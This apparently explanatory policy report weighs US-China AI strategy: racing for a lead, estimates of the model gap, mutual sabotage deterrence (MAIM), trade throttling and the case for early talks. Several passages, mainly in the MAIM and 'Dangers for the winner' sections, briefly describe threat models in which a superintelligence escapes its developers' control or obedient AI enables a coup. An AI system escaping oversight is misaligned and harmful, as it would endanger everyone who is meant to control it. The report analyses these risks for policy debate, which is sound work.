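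Anthropic also expects a continuing contest for advantage, with no finish line. This is probably more realistic than Aschenbrenner's race with a clear winner. But under his plan the United States offers China a deal once it has won, and without a finish line that may never happen. An American government could keep delaying the offer because it thought another six months would bring better terms.

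A government that knew it had won might no longer want to offer a deal. Aschenbrenner would offer one partly to avoid a standoff and last-ditch sabotage, but that reason disappears once the United States can defend itself against both. He admits that anyone with such power will struggle to resist the "terrible temptation" to use it, and he hopes the American founders' principles will be enough of a restraint.

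The best reply is that the United States would still need China's help after winning. Aschenbrenner worries a great deal about North Korea, Iran or terrorists using stolen superintelligence to make new biological weapons, and the United States could prevent this more easily if China cooperated than if it resisted. This gives Washington a lasting reason to want some agreement, though not necessarily a generous one. Congress could write the promised terms into law before the race ended, which would make it more embarrassing for a later president to refuse them, but a later Congress could repeal the law.

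### What Amodei would accept from China

By September 2026, Amodei wanted American companies to slow down without letting China get ahead. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks his rule that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes. Amodei argues that if they slowed by more than that, "unpaced" Chinese projects would pull ahead. He argues that those projects might lose control of their AI, and that if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily.

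This rule limits any American slowdown to the length of the lead, which is shorter than the delay Amodei wants. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the lead at six to nine months in July. If American companies used all of it, they would gain less than a year and have no lead left. Yet Amodei writes in the same September essay that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. The remaining time would have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down as well. His word "unpaced" implies that American companies could slow down further if Chinese developers accepted limits too.

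Amodei has described the agreement he has in mind in several ways. The narrowest version is a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. By Shultz's account of a CBS interview, this was the only treaty Amodei was willing to say the two countries could probably sign. Kornick (2026), in *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War*, reports a broader proposal for talks modelled on Cold War arms limitation to slow AI development. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he aimed to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the new incident hotline but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

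A week later Amodei seemed more open to a pause. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China but warned against the United States delaying alone. The two statements are consistent if he would accept a global freeze in principle but doubts that governments can arrange one.

These statements suggest that Amodei would accept quite strict limits on AI development if they also bound China and the United States could check compliance. He has not said that he would sell China chips in exchange for such an agreement.

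| Version | Lead it aims for | What China would get | What China would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | About two years | Non-interference and a share of peaceful benefits, once the United States is clearly winning | Non-proliferation and safety norms |
| Amodei, October 2024 | A clear advantage for a coalition of democracies, perhaps temporary | The benefits that the coalition offers to other countries | An end to competition with the democracies |
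| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months | Not specified | Cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade |
| Amodei, September to December 2026 | Enough that American companies can slow down and still stay ahead | American restraint and a lower risk of disaster, with export controls still in place | Safety coordination, or a freeze that others can verify |

Amodei's recent version has better timing than Aschenbrenner's because it lets talks begin before anyone has won. But it gives China less. A freeze would hold both countries roughly where they are, with China behind, and the export controls would keep limiting its compute. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse any pacing deal that makes second place permanent, and ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports the foreign ministry's hostile response to the September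 essay. Amodei could reasonably say that export controls are leverage and that Washington would be foolish to give them up before negotiations start. But they work as leverage only if Washington is willing to relax them in exchange for concessions, and "holding the line" suggests that Amodei is not willing to.

Other critics want Amodei to seek an agreement much more urgently. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway,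 he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

A short pause like this would fit Amodei's own rule if it were shorter than the lead. Anthropic has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and gives his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every leading American company had stopped for the same six weeks, the pause would have used up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a 12-month one. Washington could offer Beijing a pause of that length at the start of negotiations and still be ahead if the talks failed.

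## Whether the United States can obtain a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner's plan needs an American lead of about two years, and Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months. Independent estimates from 2026 mostly put the lead at between three and eight months, depending on which Chinese model the testers chose and which skills they tested. The United States would therefore have to make its lead several times longer and keep it long enough to use it, and Chinese leaders would have to recognise that they had lost.

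### The lead today

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single index. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025, but on Epoch's index it did not.

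The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and keeps some of them private. Its statistical method gives models more credit for solving harder tasks. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for that model, which the Beijing company released in June. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

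*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent estimate for models that anyone can download. It measures how much earlier a proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it was released on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better Chinese model had been released. Raschka compares public models and warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

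| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the American frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with proprietary models | About 3 months |

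News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the figure at around 3% in October. Such percentages depend heavily on the test. In late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its main index, adding more real software engineering, scientific research and unpublished problems. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place in the world to twelfth, although newer American releases may explain part of the drop. Kimi now scores 47 points on the revised index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, a gap of 28%. On the index that Raschka used, also produced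 by Artificial Analysis, the gap between these two models is 8%.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no fixed set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years, because every benchmark is a product of its era. Once every good model can solve nearly all the problems in a test, their scores are too close to show which model is better. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

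### Whether it could grow to two years

Anthropic thinks the United States could obtain a decisive lead, mainly because of compute. It expects Huawei to produce only 4% as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Washington tightened its controls, Anthropic writes, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The Huawei figures come from an analysis of the two companies' product roadmaps and the 11-fold figure from a separate study, neither of which Anthropic names in its text. Roadmaps are only plans, so the forecast will be wrong if Huawei expands production faster than expected or Nvidia runs into delays. Anthropic also gives no calculation to show that 11 times the compute would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

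Anthropic's earlier figures are easier to trace. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies probably made about 100 times as many of them. He cites June 2025 testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. Multiplying the two figures would put Chinese output at about 0.25% of the American-designed total, a sixteenth of the 4% that Anthropic now gives for Huawei against Nvidia alone. The years and companies differ, but such a large discrepancy suggests that all these numbers are rough. The American lead itself is less doubtful. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was improving but still faced major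 bottlenecks. Anthropic names two of them, the machines that print the finest circuits and the fast memory that AI chips need.

A large advantage in compute can go with a fairly small lead in models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on benchmarks after six months. Yet Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined, and that the gap with OpenAI was even wider. If Z.ai's compute budget doubled every year, as its revenue has since 2022, it would take about 40 months to grow tenfold. By that measure, Z.ai is at least 40 months behind OpenAI on compute, compared with six months on benchmarks. If its budget tripled every year instead, it would still be about 25 months behind.

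Supporters of the lead-first strategy can argue that the compute figure is a better guide to the future. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, and Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as AI takes over more of the research. 祁 also suspects that recursive self-improvement is helping American companies widen their lead again, though he asks whether the timing of new releases might explain the change. But American companies already had a huge advantage in compute in 2025, and Z.ai still got within six months of them. To produce a two-year lead, that advantage would have to make much more difference than it has so far.

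Electricity could also limit American growth. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Chinese grids keep 80 to 100% more capacity than they need, he said, compared with about 15% for American regional grids. If American companies had to wait years for power, some of their advantage in chips would go unused.

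### How a lead shrinks

American models had a much larger lead in 2023 than they have had since. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from the American think tank SCSP, estimates from Epoch's charts that the gap fell from about 26 index points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The gap narrowed even though the United States had introduced broad chip controls in October 2022. By November 2025 it had widened again to about 9 points.

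Some chips reach Chinese companies in violation of US export controls. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, on American chips that the US government won't let them import.

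Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The technique is standard, but American companies object when competitors use false accounts to do it. SCSP cites Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances, and that benchmark scores cannot show how much of the catching up came from copying.

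Stealing a finished model would shorten the lead much faster, because the thief would not have to train one. The thief would still need enough chips to run it, so a compute advantage would keep some of its value. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

Chinese companies also learn from each other, which American controls can't prevent. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that publishing models openly has helped Chinese developers stay near the frontier with limited compute. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic thinks this may be changing, since Chinese companies now seem not to be publishing their best models.

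In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved against renting chips abroad. Anthropic had pointed out in May that export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The change could matter a great deal if Alibaba and ByteDance depend on foreign data centres as heavily as the reports suggest. It may be difficult to enforce, because a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary and the operator might not know the real customer. China can also still buy Nvidia's H200, although Chhabra urged Washington in 2025 to withhold chips of that class. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new curbs among the pressures that could test the US-China détente.

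How far the United States could slow down also depends on how much Chinese progress relies on these channels. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and similar means. They think the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, it would slow down too, and the American lead would last longer than the current gap in months suggests. If it is mostly homegrown, China would keep advancing at nearly its present speed. Better defences against copying would therefore make an American pause safer, even if they never produced a two-year lead.

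### Whether anyone could tell that a lead was decisive

A decisive lead depends on matters such as whether American forces could find every Chinese missile submarine at the same time, which nobody can fully test without starting a war. Benchmarks only measure how well models solve problems that people can set and mark. American officials could learn something from exercises and simulations, but they would want to keep the most convincing results secret. If they showed Beijing exactly how they could disable its forces, Chinese engineers would start repairing the weakness, which could make the lead less decisive.

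Public evidence could easily lead the two governments to opposite conclusions. If each saw only the results that favored its own country, a Chinese leader might think the race was nearly level, while an American president might think it was almost won. In July 2026, Moonshot published results for its Kimi K3 model on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, British and American government testers published their assessment of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

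Even an undisputed lead in AI models might not give the United States a lead in military power. Chhabra, who wants the United States to lead by as much as possible, told the Senate that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base was more than twice as large as America's and that its shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times as large. He thinks this could leave China much better placed to use powerful AI for military mobilisation. Hacking is the clearest exception, because an army can use new software without building a factory. A lead in models could become a lead in cyberattacks within weeks, but using it to produce more ships and missiles might take years.

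### Whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence

China could refuse American terms for as long as it could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Fearon doubts Aschenbrenner's forecast that superintelligence would remove China's ability to retaliate. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon's 2025 chapter argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to find submarines and mobile launchers or to shoot down every missile, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

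A calculation with invented numbers shows how hard it would be to stop every Chinese nuclear weapon. Suppose China had 300 weapons and the United States had a 99% chance of stopping each one. On average three would get through, and the chance of stopping all 300 would be only about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, the United States would need a success rate of about 99.98% against each weapon. China could make this harder by adding decoys or building more launchers, and the United States would have to succeed on its first attempt.

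The calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on China's command system might disable many of them at once, which is probably the strongest reason to take Aschenbrenner's forecast seriously. But China could also prepare for such an attack by automating its launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If China did this, a growing American lead would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, even if the lead never became decisive.

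If Fearon is right, an American president with a two-year lead would still be bargaining with a country that could destroy American cities. The lead might bring better terms on trade or chips, but it would not force China to accept permanent inferiority. If he is wrong, China's motive for preventive action would be even stronger. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of losing a deterrent could make governments quick to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, even if that fear were mistaken.

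## Deterrence and threats as a substitute for winning

Aschenbrenner treats sabotage as a danger that the United States must survive to win the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now head of Meta's AI work) proposed basing policy on it. They argued that no great power would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. If the United States and China could each sabotage the other's bid for superintelligence, neither would have to win the race to stop the other from winning.

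Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named in an echo of the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, is both a prediction and a recommendation. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, separates the two because someone could accept one without the other. The prediction is that Chinese sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that governments should make such a standoff more stable, because slow development by both countries under a shared threat would be safer than one country rushing ahead.

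### How mutual sabotage would work

A state can only sabotage a project it knows about, so MAIM starts with spying. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that this spying is fairly easy. Most AI companies guard their secrets badly, and the data centres for frontier AI are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, which also leaves them exposed to attack. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands would hardly need new orders, since their job already includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it.

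Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. Today's research, in which AI assists people, doesn't count. A country that was only months ahead might use a recursion to gain a lead that others couldn't close, and its developers would be least able to supervise their systems during one. Even the country's allies would have reason to worry, because a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control would threaten them too.

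The attacks would escalate in steps. Delaney lists the possibilities in order of severity: cyberattacks on training runs, anonymous sabotage such as paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables, frequent assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes, and finally nuclear weapons, which China could use on AI infrastructure or explode high above the United States to burn out its electronics. He thinks China is much less likely to take the later steps.

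A government that expected sabotage to ruin its project would have less reason to start it. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because it relies on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for it. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of preparing the strike. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than:

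V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With D = 100 and I = 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the value of the prize exceeds about 12. If the chance falls to 10%, the value must exceed 910. Submarines that nobody can find help keep the peace because they make π, the chance of success, very small. The paper argues that a race to human-level AI has no equivalent protection, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field and leave it with no way to strike back.

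Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need a second strike, because the sabotage would come before the rival had won. It also wouldn't matter whether the victim could tell who was responsible, since the project would fail either way. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them. A threat that only works before the rival has won also pressures the weaker side to act early, as in Fearon's model of preventive action.

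Hendrycks and Khoja expect unmanaged deterrence to be dangerous, with nervous governments attacking on poor information. They want governments to tell each other in advance which activities would provoke which responses, and to keep talking as the technology changes. Developers would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival suspected a dash for a decisive lead. Over time, inspections could replace some spying.

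Most of this conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants to lock down the American labs, while MAIM depends on rivals being able to see into and reach them. His plan is safest if Chinese leaders realise too late that they have lost. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to act during the recursion, the stage that makes the American lead decisive in Aschenbrenner's plan. If they are right, the United States would probably never reach the point where he wants it to make its offer.

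Delaney argues that someone who prefers MAIM to an American victory should not want American labs to have the strongest protection against foreign hackers, because MAIM requires that spies can see in and cyberattacks can work. Otherwise China might turn to missiles. Someone who prefers to win should fortify the data centres in advance. But weak security is risky, because the hackers who could disable a model might steal it instead, and so might criminals or terrorists.

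Governments that relied on MAIM would still have to talk to each other, since a threat can't deter a government that hasn't heard it. The United States might also gain from being able to make such threats. Amodei would limit any American slowdown to the length of the American lead, but American companies could slow down for longer if Washington could reliably stop China from racing ahead.

### Where the threat could fail

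A nuclear attack is a single event that everyone would notice, whereas companies automate AI research a little at a time. China would have to decide when to act as American companies moved from today's AI-assisted research to fully automated research, and a company could move so gradually that no particular week seemed to justify an attack. Delaney calls this "salami-slicing". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, worries instead that recursive self-improvement could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

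Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years, and that governments could set earlier red lines to leave more room. They also argue that a threat doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

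That example applies less well to research than to attacks. Hackers who shut down a power grid know that the act is hostile, whereas the staff of an AI company may see each further step of automation as ordinary business. A vague threat would probably work better on a government directing the research than on several competing companies. Even so, a recursion that rivals could see is probably the most believable red line available.

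It is much less certain that rivals could see it. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but not show whether the AI running inside is answering customers' questions or designing its successor. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic of MAIM, warned that poor visibility and sudden jumps in capability could catch states off guard. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues feared that a state with bad intelligence would attack too soon.

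Hendrycks and Khoja accept both warnings but say that any race to superintelligence would carry these dangers, whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. This is a good answer to the charge that their proposal creates the dangers, but it doesn't show that the proposal would remove them. Their remedy is transparency, which requires governments that have something to hide to cooperate. Delaney adds that Chinese spies might report accurately and still not alarm their leaders. Influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and those who doubt it might not recognise an American dash for superintelligence.

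Sabotage also has to delay the rival long enough to matter. Delaney counts a Chinese campaign as successful only if it sets American AI back by at least six months. The American lead is roughly three to eight months, so a six-month delay might bring China about level, provided Chinese developers could keep up their pace without new American models to copy. If the lead were two years, the same delay would leave the United States 18 months ahead, and China would have to succeed several more times to catch up.

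American companies could move their work to hardened underground sites or spread it over many locations. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take so much time and effort that a company would fall behind its competitors. They may be right for the next few years. But if companies could protect their data centres later, sabotage would achieve most while the lead was small and the data centres were still exposed. That is also when Chinese leaders would be least sure they needed it.

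Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that the threat would give a racing country enough reason to stop. A country that stops loses its AI programme, which is much the same as what it would lose to a rival's sabotage, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

How strong this objection is depends on what the other country is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs as supporters of racing see them:

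| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 for each | 0 for the United States, 4 for China |
| United States races | 4 for the United States, 0 for China | 2 for each |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this account and warn against reading much into the table's numbers beyond their order. But the table helps show what a threat of sabotage would change.

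Suppose China keeps racing and threatens to sabotage the American programme unless the United States stops. Stopping is worth 0 to the United States. Rehman and his colleagues argue that if a sabotaged programme is also worth 0, the United States does better by continuing whenever it has any chance of success.

If China holds back too, stopping is worth 3 to the United States, which it would give up by making a dash. A dash would be worth 4 × (1 − q), where q is the chance that Chinese sabotage succeeds, so a q above 25% would be enough to deter the United States. If winning were worth 10 instead of 4, q would have to be above 70%.

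A threat of sabotage is therefore much stronger when the country making it also promises restraint. Such a threat could protect a slowdown that both governments had accepted, but it is a poor way to make one country stop while the other carries on. Delaney similarly expects that China would provoke the United States to escalate if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead. He also expects that if China were frightened enough to use sabotage, it would probably accept limits on its own AI.

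Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat could be useful even against a country determined to race. That country would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid an attack. Refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". The phrase is vague about the most dangerous part of the proposal. If cyberattacks and warnings had already failed, the remaining steps would presumably include missile strikes.

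Rehman and his colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the bid for dominance, and that disrupting such a bid would be self-defence. They expect opinion to shift as governments grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. But opinion might shift too slowly. If Chinese missiles destroyed an American data centre, the president would struggle to persuade voters that China had acted in self-defence.

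Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he estimates a 60% chance that China will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted.

The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down, or two such cases for every three in which the United States gives way. Refusing to back down need not lead to nuclear war, and a campaign that began with cyberattacks would leave time to negotiate. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and they aren't fully independent, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected fierce retaliation. Still, 17% is a very high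 risk of an open confrontation between two nuclear powers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are cautious about deterrence for similar reasons. They list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, and say that carefully designed deterrence could "perhaps" be an alternative to racing. They are more confident about cooperation, which they think would make the other side less likely to race and bring other benefits.

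### Economic pressure in exchange for a deal

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, propose a way to pressure China without attacking anything. Their October 2026 article in Lawfare is subtitled "Trade Throttling for Pacing", where "trade" is probably a verb. Washington would threaten to throttle China to get a deal, and would presumably hold back or lift the throttling once China agreed to slow down.

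Goldstein and Salib want a mutual deal because they think China will refuse one that keeps it in second place. The United States would therefore have to slow its own companies too, and the terms would have to give China a way to catch up. A common ceiling on AI capabilities would do this. American companies would reach the ceiling first and then wait, so the United States would lose some or all of its lead. In return, China would slow down, which an American lead alone can't achieve.

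The obvious things to throttle are advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power. The United States and its allies control much of the supply, and losing access would slow Chinese AI directly. A general tariff would hurt Chinese exporters but leave the country's AI labs running. Threats to restrict compute are also more credible than threats of sabotage, because American officials can impose controls by changing a rule, tighten them gradually and remove them if China complies, without attacking a nuclear power.

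Supporters of the lead-first strategy want to restrict the same goods, but they would do so whatever China did. Goldstein and Salib's plan works only if the restrictions depend on China's choice, because China has no reason to comply if it will be punished anyway. Each control that Washington makes permanent is therefore one it can no longer use as a threat.

Washington still has some unused leverage, because Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200 under licence. The Commerce Department's November move against renting chips abroad could also give it leverage, if Washington were willing to reverse it. But if the threat failed and Washington carried it out, the American lead might grow, and China would have a stronger motive for preventive action. The plan is safest if China gives in before the throttling has done much damage.

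China can also restrict supplies that the United States needs. In autumn 2025, Beijing put new restrictions on shipments of rare earths, metals needed for many high-technology products. According to The Wire China, this forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls as part of a one-year trade truce. Trump and Xi agreed to the truce in South Korea that October. This was the most relevant recent test of such threats, and the United States gave way on the kind of measure that Goldstein and Salib's plan would probably require. To make the threat credible, Washington would have to show that it could endure Chinese retaliation for longer than China could do without American chips.

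American policy may also be too unsettled for such a threat. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and compute. They think a middle path is more likely than either. Goldstein and Salib's plan would require Washington to enforce the controls strictly enough to hurt and then be ready to bargain them away. A muddled compromise could easily fail at both. Chinese companies might find ways round the controls, and Chinese officials might doubt that Washington would ever lift them.

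Supporters of pressure often assume that the side with more leverage will get the better deal. Townhall's opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* expresses this assumption in its title, but it opens with a conversation that shows how such a deal might look from Beijing. The writer told a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark in a conference room is weak evidence of Chinese policy, but it fits Goldstein and Salib's view that China will be wary of any agreement that leaves it the weaker party.

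The pressure may also weaken over time. After the 2025 truce, The Wire China described both countries as rushing to loosen the other's economic hold on them. If China learns to make more of its own advanced chips, it will have less to fear from a threat to cut off American ones. New sources of rare earths outside China would help the United States withstand retaliation, but they wouldn't restore China's need for American chips. A president who wanted to exchange throttling for pacing would therefore have a reason to start negotiating while China still needed those chips.

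## The arguments for opening talks now

Supporters of early talks argue that American chips may lose their value as a bargaining tool, that the race is dangerous even for the winner, that mistrust drives the race, and that an agreement takes years to prepare. Each argument rests on its own premises, so refuting one does not refute the others.

### Dangers for the winner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against racing to superintelligence by using the assumptions behind the case for it. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If so, they argue, a country that tries to win the race has to get past three dangers, one after another.

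To secure a decisive lead, the United States would first have to avoid a war with China. It could do so if China didn't realise what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have no reason to race. It could also do so if American developers could hide their progress, but hiding a project that needs enormous data centres is probably impossible. The third possibility is that China still expected to win, but then it would be so close behind that American developers would have no time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either. It could stop China from keeping up by stealing the research, but China would then have more reason to attack.

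American developers would then have to keep control of what they had built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely the developers are to fail, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes failure worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat if it escaped. It would also have to improve very quickly to get that far ahead, perhaps too quickly for its developers to adapt their methods of control. Finally, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. That would make a coup much easier, and the United States could lose the democracy it was trying to protect.

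Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans in every intellectual field. They argue that making AI do what its developers intend would prevent only some of the disasters they describe. Someone could still use obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. They also think racing makes safety research less useful. A test for dangerous abilities helps only if a developer is able to stop when its model fails. And if a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next.

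Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race. Judging by what China's government says and does in public, they doubt that it is racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could start one. The evidence on whether China is racing is mixed. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) describes Chinese labs as just as focused on superintelligence as American ones. A government can be less focused on superintelligence than its companies are, but probably not for long if the companies succeed.

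These critics of racing disagree about whether superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* depends on such an advantage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would occur. They suggest that a country might dominate a rival whose AI was fifteen levels behind, but not one whose AI was a single level behind. If they are right, winning the race is worth less, but the danger of war would remain for as long as Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence would be decisive.

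Aschenbrenner could accept most of these warnings. He wants a long lead because he thinks a close race would be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead to make AI safe. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what its developers intended.

A harder problem is that China might not agree to stop, even if racing is dangerous. If the United States held back and China raced anyway, the United States would still face most of the same dangers and would also fall behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They answer that no government is certain to race, and that each is less likely to do so if the other holds back. Whether they are right depends on what is driving the race.

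### Whether mistrust drives the race

Supporters of racing believe it is the better choice for each country whatever the other does. If they are right, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and reassurance is useless, because Washington would prefer to race even if it knew for certain that China would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a *trust dilemma* instead. Each would prefer that both hold back, and wants to race only if it expects the other to race. Information can then change what governments do, because a government that became confident its rival would hold back would no longer want to race.

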